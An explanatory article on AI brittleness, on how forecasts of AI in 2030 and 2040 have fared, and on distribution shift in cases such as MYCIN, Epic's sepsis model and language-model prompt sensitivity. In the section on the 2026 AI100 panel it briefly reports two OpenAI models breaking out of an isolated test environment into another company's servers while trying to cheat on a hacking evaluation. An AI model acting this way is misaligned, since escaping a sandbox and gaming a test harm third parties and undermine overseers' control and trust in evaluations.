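# The spread of AI through society by the 2040s: brittleness, forecasts and economic effects

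## What brittleness and pervasive use mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for work that takes thought when people do it, such as recognising a face, diagnosing an infection or drafting a contract. For most of the field's history, a successful system did one job, but forecasters have long expected that to change. Official outlooks such as *Global Trends 2040*, from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), describe a progression from spam filters and autopilots to machines that might one day match human understanding. Forecasters usually predict that AI systems, now narrow and easily broken, will become general and dependable within about two decades, and that by the 2040s they will be used in most of economic and social life.

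That forecast combines the claims that AI will become less brittle, that people will use it almost everywhere, and that this use will change the economy. Any one of these can be true without the others. According to O'Reilly's *What If AI in 2026 and Beyond*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton think that even an AI with fully general abilities would take decades to spread through the economy. If they are right, AI could become dependable long before it became pervasive. Spam filters are an example of the reverse, since they reached nearly every inbox but can only filter spam. And a tool that worked perfectly and that every worker used might save each of them only one minute a day, about 0.2 per cent of an eight-hour shift, which economists would struggle to detect in the national accounts.

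### Models, agents and benchmarks

Most AI today consists of trained models. In an ordinary program, a programmer spells out each step. To make a trained model, engineers set up a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, feed it examples, and run a procedure that changes the numbers gradually until the outputs are close to the right answers. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, and often nobody could. The most common kind of model is the neural network, in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers.

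A language model is a neural network that engineers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Because so much human work involves reading and writing, a single language model can translate a letter, explain a tax rule and write a program. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model sends a command to a tool, receives the result as new input, and repeats the process until the job is done or something stops it.

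Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. One of the best known came from the ImageNet contest, in which entrants had to sort more than a million pictures into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got 15 per cent wrong, against 26 per cent for the runner-up, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. By 2017 many entrants were down to 5 per cent and the organisers ended the contest. Such scores have a limitation. Testers hold back some pictures from training, but, as Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, they almost always draw them at random from the same collection as the training pictures. A good score is therefore evidence of how well a model handles pictures similar to those it was trained on.

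### From expert systems to neural networks

Brittleness is the tendency of a system to work well within certain conditions and fail sharply outside them. In the 1980s, AI researchers complained that expert systems, the leading AI technology of the day, were brittle. An expert system combined a general procedure for drawing inferences with rules that its builders had extracted from human specialists. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a medical rule that linked excess bilirubin to high pallor.

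Anyone could inspect the rules and follow the reasoning from facts to conclusion, and if the rules were right, the system did not produce made-up answers. But the rules were hard to get. Specialists often could not put what they knew into words, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), and turning what they could say into formal rules took long, expensive collaboration. Builders therefore kept each system to a narrow domain, meaning a limited set of tasks and conditions. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that the success of such a system often came from this narrow focus.

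John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", used MYCIN to show how an expert system can fail outside its domain. MYCIN advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It applied rules to a patient's symptoms and laboratory results to recommend antibiotics, and within its domain it scored better than practising physicians and as well as specialists. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) described a case in which a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines. MYCIN, which had rules about bacteria and drugs but none about death, recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera well before the course was over.

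McCarthy used "brittle" to mean that such systems were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually gave no sign when they had reached its limits. The second fault is more dangerous. When a user entered a bacterium identified only after MYCIN was finished, the program returned "unrecognized response", so a doctor could see that it had failed, but its advice on cholera looked like any other advice.

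Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, thought that brittle AI programs lacked general knowledge. They argued that a person whose specialist knowledge runs out falls back on broader and weaker knowledge, down to facts so obvious that no encyclopedia prints them. They proposed typing that knowledge in. By 2017 the Cyc project had accumulated 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules, but in 2021 IEEE Spectrum judged it still nowhere near general intelligence.

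John Holland of the University of Michigan instead blamed brittleness on the absence of learning. In *Induction* (1986), Holland and his co-authors called brittleness "characteristic of most expert systems in AI" and proposed rule systems that would avoid it by revising themselves. Bull and Kovacs describe the mechanism in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*. Each rule is a short string in which some positions can be wildcards, so the condition 1#1 matches both 101 and 111. Rules compete to act. A rule whose action earns a reward gains strength and passes part of the gain back to the rules that led to it, while a procedure modelled on natural selection recombines strong rules into new ones. The hope was that broad rules would cover unfamiliar cases until the system developed more exact ones from experience, an arrangement that *Adaptive Computation*, a review of Holland's legacy,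 calls a default hierarchy. In 2006, in Husbands's *An Interview with John Holland*, Holland regretted the field's early notion that "you can just put it all in as expertise".

Holland's full system was hard to get working, and interest in it waned for some years. The broader idea that machines should learn their rules succeeded with deep learning, but brittleness remained. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) argues that this old weakness of expert systems applies equally to systems trained on large amounts of data. The cause was now gaps in the training examples instead of gaps in the rules.

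Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, calls an algorithm brittle when it "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions", a definition that fits both generations. A speech system may handle a sentence from a New Yorker and fail on the same sentence from someone in Appalachia. A car's vision system may lose a lane marking under patchy snow because the visible edges no longer match the pattern it learned, while a human driver sees the same fragments and infers from experience where the line must run. Engineers tend to respond to such failures by collecting more examples, but Cummings doubts that this can go on indefinitely, since each new sensor or condition calls for more data. Cummings also held that machine learning fundamentally lacks the kind of inference the driver makes, but the definition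 does not depend on that judgement, which was about the systems of 2021.

Lohn, then at Georgetown University, accepted the usual meaning of "brittle" but disputed that it described neural networks. Calling a system brittle implies that it works well within its limits, and Lohn argued that neural networks did not, by safety engineers' standards. The best image classifiers of 2020 failed on more than one picture in a hundred. Aviation standards allow even the least critical equipment only about one failure per thousand hours. A camera system that classifies ten pictures a second would process 36 million in that time, so it would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet even the lowest standard. Car makers' standards start at a level a thousand times stricter.

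Lohn's other objection was that performance outside the limits declines gradually. He took a thousand ImageNet pictures, damaged them in ten ways, such as blur, noise, darkening and blocked patches, at ten strengths, and ran five existing networks on them without retraining. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, although some curves dropped faster than others, and many small blocked patches did more harm than one large patch of the same total area. Published results for the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2 looked similar. It got about 5 per cent of words wrong on clean read speech, slightly fewer than human transcribers. Both got 22 to 23 per cent wrong with Indian accents. The machine did clearly worse than people in real background noise, with 22 per cent of words wrong against 12, but its performance did not collapse.

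This correction is useful but limited. Average accuracy over a thousand pictures can fall smoothly even though each picture flips from right to wrong at one particular strength of blur, and anyone who depends on a single answer is exposed to that sudden change. Blur and noise also vary by degree, whereas the cholera patient was a different kind of case from those MYCIN's builders had in mind. We can learn little about such cases from experiments with blurred pictures.

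### Capability, reliability and robustness

Much of the disagreement about how good AI is comes from treating three properties as one. A company might, for example, use a system that reads suppliers' invoices and enters the supplier, date and amount in its accounts.

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. If the invoice reader reads a crumpled, handwritten bill correctly even once, it has that capability, and a salesperson can truthfully demonstrate it.

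Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds on repeats of the same kind of task. Suppose the company feeds in 1,000 ordinary printed invoices from its regular suppliers and the system processes 980 correctly. Its reliability on these invoices is 98 per cent, but somebody still has to find the 20 wrong entries.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when wording, inputs or surroundings change. For example, a program that reads invoices may be given one with the total moved to the top of the page, or one photographed in bad light. A German firm writes 1.250,00 where a British one would write 1,250.00, so the program may record a bill for 1,250 euros as 1.25. A program that reads 95 per cent of such invoices correctly is fairly robust, but one that reads only 60 per cent correctly is brittle, even if it did well on its first thousand invoices.

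In these terms, Lohn's complaint about failures on familiar pictures is about reliability, while the damaged pictures tested robustness. The remedies differ too. More training on German invoices will fix the errors on those invoices, but the company still won't know what will go wrong next. McCarthy's point about hidden limits also matters here, because a program that stops and flags the German bill takes two minutes of a clerk's time, while one that enters 1.25 without comment may lose the company a supplier.

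### Available, used, relied on

"Pervasive" is ambiguous too, because it can describe a system that is widely available, widely used, or widely relied on without a human check. An invoice reader is available to almost every business once the common accounting packages include it, but businesses may not have switched it on. Those that have may ask a clerk to compare every entry with the original, or they may let payments go out without anyone looking.

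These senses can differ greatly. By 1984 MYCIN had existed for years and had outscored practising physicians, but it was not in routine use. When McCarthy asked specialists whether it would be right to sell copies to doctors with home computers, some approved, provided someone kept the program up to date. Others thought it was far from usable because it could not detect when a case was beyond its abilities. They were disagreeing about how much doctors would rely on it. A doctor who treats the program as one opinion among several will treat the cholera patient's diarrhoea whatever the program advises.

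People can also come to rely on a system without deciding to. *Blindness in Designing* (1988), a NASA technical report, warned of "undue faith" in programs for air traffic control, medical diagnosis and power plants when nobody could know how those programs would behave in untested situations. Cummings describes the same problem on the road. Several Tesla drivers died with the Autopilot driver-assistance feature switched on, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while a human was meant to be supervising. People were relying on systems that were supposed to be used under supervision, and in Cummings's reading, inattentive drivers had not realised that the cars still needed their judgement.

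The number of firms that "use AI" therefore doesn't show whether people still have to check the AI's output, which probably matters most to the economic claim. A company whose clerk rereads every invoice that AI prepares spends less time on typing but still needs the clerk.

A brittle system can still spread. Most invoices are ordinary, so a system that handles only ordinary ones is still worth buying. People also change the work to suit the system. MYCIN's designers had users type single words or set phrases so that the program didn't have to understand free English. An operator of driverless cars can keep them to sunny, dry places, and a large company can tell its suppliers which invoice template to use. Other safeguards may catch the failures that remain. Lohn notes that car makers' standards allow engineers to build a function of the highest safety grade from two independent components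 of a lower grade, and that a person who can step in serves a similar purpose. Some failures, such as a stray advertisement in an inbox, do no harm and don't need to be caught.

Brittleness matters more when a system is widely used. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 is so unusual that the AI model reading it fails. A firm that handles 200 invoices a month will meet such an invoice about once in four years and may never think about it. Across a million invoices a day, there will be about 100 such failures daily. The failures may also happen together. Lohn observes that differences between human operators give a fleet some protection against failing all at once in the same way, and copies of a single model lack those differences. If a tax authority redesigns its standard invoice and the model misreads the new form, every company that runs the model will make the same mistake at the same time.

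## What earlier forecasts said about AI in 2030 and 2040

The forecast that AI will outgrow its brittleness and spread into most of daily life is now old enough to check partly. The best-known official version is *Global Trends 2040*, published in 2021 by the US National Intelligence Council, which does long-term analysis for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The council wrote that by 2040 AI, together with other technologies, would benefit "almost every aspect of life", including health care, transport, schooling, everyday software and crop yields. AI would transform almost all industries, create some kinds of job and eliminate others, and many people would work in teams with machines. The council made no prediction about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that might match or exceed a person's understanding and capacity to learn. In its chart of machine intelligence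 from 1970 to 2060, it wrote only that AGI's emergence and capability "are unclear".

It is hard to see how most of these predictions could turn out wrong, because the council set no thresholds. An app that helps a few farmers water their fields would count as a benefit to agriculture. In the same chapter, the council estimated that biotechnology might affect 20 per cent of global economic activity by 2040, but it gave no figure for AI.

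The chart is easier to check. It groups everything from spam filters to autonomous vehicles as systems that perform one specific task, and the only category beyond that is AGI. The language models people use in 2026 fit neither. They draft contracts and write programs, but a top model could read an analogue clock correctly only about half the time, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026).

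### Life in 2030, as seen from 2016

More specific predictions came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that convenes a panel of experts every five years. The first panel had 17 members and was chaired by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), described a typical North American city in 2030. That year is still four years away, but several of the predictions already look right or wrong.

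The panel made its boldest predictions about transport. It predicted that self-driving vehicles would "soon be commonplace", that people in cities would own fewer cars and live further from work, and that traffic jams would become obsolete. It also cited another forecaster's prediction that self-driving cars would be in wide use by 2020. That year, the public could hail a driverless car in parts of the Phoenix area and almost nowhere else. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but most people still drive themselves and traffic jams persist. The panel's prediction that the vehicles in wide use in 2030 would look and work much like those of 2016 has held up well.

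The experts' confidence was understandable. In 2004 no team's self-driving car finished a desert course set by the US Defense Department's research agency, and by 2016 Google's cars had covered more than 1.5 million miles, many of them on city streets. This was good evidence that the cars could drive themselves, but 1.5 million miles was too few to show whether they were as safe as American drivers, who cover very roughly 80 million miles for each death on the road.

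The panel hedged on home robots. It expected research on robot arms to be useful in the home eventually, "perhaps around 2025", and special-purpose robots to deliver packages and clean offices. But AI100 also noted that earlier hopes for home robots had mostly gone unmet, because real houses have stairs, the hardware is hard to build, and people would pay for few of the possible uses. The panel expected cost and technical limits to keep robots in narrow jobs "for the foreseeable future". The robot vacuum cleaner was the successful home robot in 2016 and still is, although some companies now offer or demonstrate humanoid helpers. The 2025 date was too early, but the panel was right about the limits, so the forecast's accuracy depends on which of these statements is scored.

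The panel did better on medicine. It thought that fully automated radiology would probably not arrive by 2030, and that software would sort scans by urgency or give a second opinion. It reasoned that the hard part of a radiologist's job is judging whether a slightly darker smudge in the liver might be cancer, rather than telling a liver from a kidney, and that strict regulations govern such judgements. In the same year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals now use the kind of software the panel described and still employ radiologists.

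The panel predicted that schools would use AI tutors and other teaching aids much more widely but keep human teachers. It blamed slow progress up to then on a lack of money and a lack of evidence that the tools worked. According to The Decoder, four in five US students use AI for schoolwork, but only half of middle and high schools have a policy on it.

On employment, the panel made the safe prediction that AI would replace some human labour and assist the rest. It took more of a risk in predicting that AI and robots would go into industries that struggle to attract young workers, such as farming, food processing, warehouses and factories. The most discussed sign of job losses in 2026 is among young office workers. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab studied workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI already does part of the job, such as programming and customer service. In June 2026 their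 employment was 19 per cent below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of people the same age in less affected jobs, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). However, an Anthropic study found slower hiring of young people but no extra unemployment, and researchers found that AI had no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. If the Stanford estimate is right, the panel foresaw the disruption but not that young office workers would be among the first affected.

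A more general mistake throughout the 2016 report was the panel's belief that each use of AI needed "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". If that had stayed true, AI would have spread one job at a time, as expert systems did. The panel also expected researchers to revive older methods once they met the "inevitable limitations" of relying on deep learning alone, and it listed theorem proving among the techniques that were losing attention. Instead, developers trained deep learning models with far more text and computing power, and the resulting models could do many jobs without being rebuilt for each one.

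### The panels of 2021 and 2026

The second panel mostly covered different subjects from the first. Littman, Ajunwa and Berger (2021) explain in *Annotations on the 2016 Report* that the first panel had kept to North America and left out military uses, whereas theirs discussed national security, the "AI race" and the differences between countries' rules. The second panel was also more pessimistic about harm. When the 2016 panel mentioned possible harms, it usually also described a better future that careful deployment could bring. Littman and colleagues thought that by 2021 many of these harms were no longer hypothetical and that better technology alone would not fix them.

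This was a real improvement, but it did not help the panel foresee how the technology was about to change. Its report came out in September 2021, 14 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Infobae, the 2026 panel admits that its predecessor did not see ChatGPT coming. The earlier panel missed it despite its expertise; AI100 (2021) presented its "insider's" view of the field as one of the things that made the study unique. In Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the organisers of a talk by the third panel's chair promised that it would explain why the field's insiders had underestimated how far developers could get by enlarging the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

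That chair was Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, whose 12-member panel published its report on 10 November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's conclusions, including that AI is already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, fields that people had "believed to be beyond its reach". The panel adds that few people foresaw where AI would be in 2026, and that the next five years should surprise us just as much if the pace continues. The tone has changed since 2016, when the first panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat, and thought machines with lasting goals of their own unlikely in the near future. The third panel's report describes how two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and into the servers of another company,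 Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on an evaluation of their hacking skills, for which OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards, but nobody had told them to do it.

Wooldridge's panel calls progress impossible to predict but still makes some predictions. It expects laboratories run by AI to be normal within a decade, and it considers plumbing and electrical work out of AI's reach for the foreseeable future. It also thinks that adding more data and computing power, the method behind the past five years of progress, is close to its limits. High-quality training data is running short, and the cost of developing a leading model has risen from about $5 million in 2021 to about $500 million. The panel therefore expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason before they answer. The 2016 panel also expected deep learning to run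 into its limits and was wrong, which is a reason for caution, although the current panel gives more concrete grounds. The current panel seems to share that caution, since it writes, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*).

### Canvasses and scenarios

In autumn 2023, researchers at Elon University in North Carolina asked technology experts what people would gain and lose as AI spread by 2040. More than 300 replied, many with short essays. The experts didn't have to agree on a text, as a panel does, so the canvass kept the more unusual opinions that panels tend to remove. Many of the experts expected AI to force big changes in work, politics and even what people think it means to be human. The researchers chose whom to invite and the experts chose whether to answer, so the sample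 was not representative. The number of people who held a view is therefore weak evidence of how likely it is to come true, and the canvass is more useful as a collection of reasons for hope and worry.

Expectations about AI depend heavily on who is asked. When the Pew Research Center asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 56 per cent of AI experts expected it to be positive, compared with 17 per cent of the public, according to Infobae.

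The British government decided not to predict at all. Its Government Office for Science began with five uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would own and control it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would get on. Officials and outside experts combined different answers into five scenarios for 2030:

- Anyone can obtain powerful and unpredictable AI agents.
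- Companies automate so many tasks that workers and the public turn against AI.
- Many moderately capable systems are in circulation and criminals make heavy use of them.
- Very capable systems run much of the economy although nobody can be sure they are safe.
- AI disappoints.

The authors told readers not to treat any of the five futures as a forecast. A department was meant to ask whether a policy it was considering would still work in each of them.

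Elements of nearly all these scenarios are present in late 2026. AI agents have broken into a company's servers, and young programmers may be losing work. Americans lost almost $21 billion to internet fraud and other online crime in 2025, 26 per cent more than the year before, and the third AI100 panel attributes much of the rise to AI. Even the disappointing scenario has some support, since the panel found that AI "is not yet paying its way" in company returns or national statistics. Scenarios this broad are useful for testing policies, but a government cannot use them to decide which future to spend most of its money preparing for.

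### Forecasters who keep score

Checking whether forecasters err in one direction requires dated predictions that someone later grades. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, ends his annual State of AI Report with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades those from the previous year. Each prediction names an event, a threshold and a deadline. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if each partly right prediction counts as half a hit.

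This record is better than it sounds, because most of the predictions are about events that rarely happen in a given year. Examples in *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) include the failure of the chipmaker Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm, and the arrival of an open model better than OpenAI's o1. However, Benaich's team grades its own predictions, and it graded 5 of the 10 from 2025 as partial, the category that leaves the most room for generous grading.

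When the team was wrong, it was mostly about timing. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China within a year. The prediction was wrong for 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The team's accuracy also varied by subject. On its predictions up to 2024, with half credit for partly correct ones, it scored 75 per cent for what AI companies would do and 63 per cent for research, but only 38 per cent each for investment and geopolitics.

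Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, sat on the 2016 AI100 panel but has since been much less hopeful about driverless cars. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel, and promised to score it every New Year. Many of the predictions give an earliest date, such as 2035 for an affordable robot that can find its way around almost any American home. In 2023 he concluded that progress would be even slower overall than the list implied.

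A "no earlier than" prediction can only fail if progress is fast, so an author who makes many of them about slow-moving fields will score well. Brooks still deserves credit, because in 2018 many people in the industry expected driverless cars much sooner than he did. His prediction about language looks weaker. He expected a conversational program that keeps track of long-term context and avoids obvious repetition no earlier than 2023 in the laboratory and 2025 in general use. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which did a good part of this, to the public in November 2022.

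These forecasts seem too optimistic in some fields and too pessimistic in others, with no overall lean either way. Forecasters expected too much of driving, and the 2021 panel expected too little of language models. The evidence of too much optimism is weaker for household robots, because the 2016 panel attached a warning to its date and Benaich's team was too pessimistic, predicting that investment in humanoid robots would fade. In mathematics, the 2016 remark about theorem proving described what researchers were working on and did not predict that machines would fail at it. The best evidence that people underrated AI in mathematics is the 2026 panel's recollection, and people can misremember what they used to believe. Still, models now beat human baselines at competition mathematics, and the 2016 panel, which described years of separate work for each application, gave readers no reason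 to expect that from systems that also write poems and computer code.

The difference between capability and reliability may explain much of this pattern. A language model is useful even if it succeeds only some of the time, because a writer can discard a bad paragraph and ask for another, and a mathematician can check a proof. A self-driving car has to get nearly every turn right, in weather and traffic that its makers can't control. Forecasters who relied on impressive demonstrations would therefore expect too much of self-driving cars. Language models could spread as soon as their output was good enough to be useful after someone checked and corrected it.

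If so, the 2026 panel has better grounds for its view of plumbing than people once had for thinking mathematics was safe from AI. Plumbers work with their hands in unfamiliar houses, where a mistake can cause a flood. A laboratory is an easier place for AI because its owners can design it around the machines and repeat an experiment that goes wrong. But the panel gave no date for plumbing beyond "the foreseeable future", which may be short given the panel's own account of how predictable AI is.

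## Why AI systems fail when conditions change

An AI system that correctly reads 98 per cent of a company's usual invoices can do far worse on German ones, even though a clerk would soon get used to them. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers used to train a system and the data it receives in use. A distribution describes how often each kind of case turns up. Here, P is the training distribution and Q is the distribution in use.

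### What training controls

Write x for an input, such as a chest X-ray, and y for the right answer, such as "pneumonia". A model f turns x into an answer f(x), and a loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how wrong that answer is. In the simplest version the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. Engineers collect examples from P, and the training procedure adjusts f to lower the average loss on them. With enough examples, that average is close to the expected loss under P:

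R(f; P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

People who use the model care about R(f; Q), the same quantity with the cases drawn from Q. The two differ by

R(f; Q) − R(f; P) = Σ [Q(x, y) − P(x, y)] × ℓ(f(x), y)

where the sum runs over every possible pair of input and right answer. Training lowers R(f; P). Q appears nowhere in the procedure, so nothing in it keeps the difference small. If some kind of case never occurs under P, the model's answers to it have no effect on the training loss, and two models with identical training scores can give opposite answers.

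A distribution combines how common each input is with what the right answer to that input is: P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x). Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes. A hospital with older patients produces X-rays that look different on average, although any given X-ray still means the same thing. At other times the relation between input and answer changes. For example, 1.250 means one and a quarter on a British invoice but one thousand two hundred and fifty on a German one, so more training on British invoices only makes a model more certain of the wrong reading.

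A model can fail on rare cases even when P and Q are identical. If a kind of case occurs once in 10,000 examples, getting it wrong every time adds only 0.0001 to the expected loss. A training set of 5,000 examples has a 61 per cent chance of containing no such case.

### Shortcuts

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia on X-rays, and half the patients in the training data have it. The appearance of the lungs points to the right diagnosis 85 per cent of the time. But staff use a portable machine for most of the very ill, and that machine leaves a mark in the corner of the picture. The mark's presence or absence matches the diagnosis 95 per cent of the time.

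The training procedure contains no information that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. A model that relies on the mark gets 5 per cent of patients wrong, and one that relies on the lungs gets 15 per cent wrong, so training favours the first.

If the two cues go wrong independently of each other, they will disagree on about 1,850 of 10,000 training patients. The mark will be right for about 1,425 of those and the lungs for about 425. A model that uses both cues therefore makes the fewest mistakes by following the mark whenever they disagree, which gives the same answers as ignoring the lungs.

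A second hospital uses whichever machine is free, so the mark matches the diagnosis only half the time, but the lungs are as informative as before. The model's accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 50, no better than chance, while a model that relied on the lungs would still score 85.

Testing the model on more patients from the first hospital would not have revealed the problem, and neither would the model's own confidence. When the mark and the lungs point to different answers, the mark is right 77 per cent of the time in the first hospital, so a model calibrated there will be 77 per cent confident when it follows the mark. In the second hospital, it will be right in 15 per cent of those cases. To avoid this, the developers would have had to choose a model that made three times as many errors on all the data they had.

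Researchers call this shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of it. Hospital data contains many such shortcuts. *Toward universal representations of the living* describes pneumonia detectors that relied on traces of the scanner's brand or on one site's way of working. It also describes how a system meant to warn of sudden decline could rely on how often staff order tests and check on a patient. Such a system works as long as staff keep their habits, but its warnings partly reflect what they already suspect.

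### A sepsis alarm in new hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model.

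Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the scores of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled results from multiple hospitals, covering 922,754 cases, and found a similar AUC of 0.65.

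Distribution shift doesn't explain all of this gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher alarm threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it can't explain a low AUC, because AUC measures performance across all thresholds.

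The differences between hospitals are better evidence of shift. In outside tests, the Epic sepsis model's scores have ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model probably also used a shortcut, because one of its inputs was whether the patient was getting antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection.

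In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. This is a large improvement, but all four sites had adjusted the model first, so these figures don't show how well it works as delivered. Even after adjustment, the same score meant different things in different places. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan would have needed to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. Staff would also have faced 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours.

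Recent tests of image-reading models have found performance losses ranging from trivial to serious. In all six studies that *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed, models did worse on outside data. One network's false alarms rose from 6 to 30 per 100 healthy patients when researchers tried it on older people with injuries. Another network, whose developers had used good data from several hospitals, fell only from 92.3 to 91.1 per cent accuracy. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, every model did worse on outside data, with AUC falling by 0.12 on average.

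Some models also perform well in new settings. A detector of bleeding in the brain scored 0.96 on scans from an Iraqi emergency hospital with mostly young patients, according to *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation*. But at its default threshold it caught only 77 per cent of the positive images, so a hospital that used it without resetting the threshold would have missed many. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, calls such losses "an expected consequence of dataset shift". The evidence supports that, although the size of the losses is hard to predict.

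### Reworded questions and strange formats

Developers train language models on so much text that few questions are entirely new to them, but an ordinary question can still be phrased or formatted in an unusual way. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Sclar and colleagues found in 2024 that two prompt formats with the same meaning could produce accuracies up to 76 percentage points apart, though this was the worst case and the models are now old. Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrases on 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that the wording could change which model performed best.

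Newer models still have the problem in a milder form. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that all the models it covers were sensitive to changes that kept a question's meaning, and that leading commercial models lost about as much accuracy as open ones. Changes to the surface of the text reduced accuracy most, while paraphrases did little harm and occasionally helped. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) is more reassuring, with four models making much the same choices on 262 reworded prompts as on the originals. In both cases, however, a language model wrote the paraphrases, and its tidy sentences may be easier for another model to handle than what people type in a hurry. According to *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), larger models have been more robust in some tests, but even strong ones have done much worse on the least favourable wording, which is hard to identify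 beforehand.

Irrelevant details can also mislead a model. In 2024 researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems. One problem asked how many kiwis someone had picked and mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. The models seem to have learned to use every number they are given, since nearly every number in a school problem is there for a reason. The best current models probably make this mistake much less often.

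Tests that use unfamiliar vocabulary are cleaner, because a conventional program can serve as a control. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes results on 360 planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks in a given order. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205 of them, and LAMA, a conventional program that searches through possible moves, solved 204. Researchers then scrambled the descriptions to hide what the puzzles were about, without changing the logic. LAMA again solved 204, but GPT-5 solved 152. Google's Gemini fell only from 155 to 146, so the weakness varies considerably between models.

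### Clocks and uneven capability

AI systems often perform at expert level on some tasks but fail at others that people find easy. This uneven capability is also called jaggedness, and its best-known example in 2026 is reading analogue clocks. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In March 2026 the best model on ClockBench, a test with 180 designs of analogue clock, was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was right about half the time, against about 90 per cent for people. (Stanford HAI gives the model's score as 50.1 per cent in its summary and 50.6 in its chart.) People often cite the olympiad and clock results as if they came from the same model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released after the olympiad, read only 28.9 per cent of the clocks correctly, according to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*.

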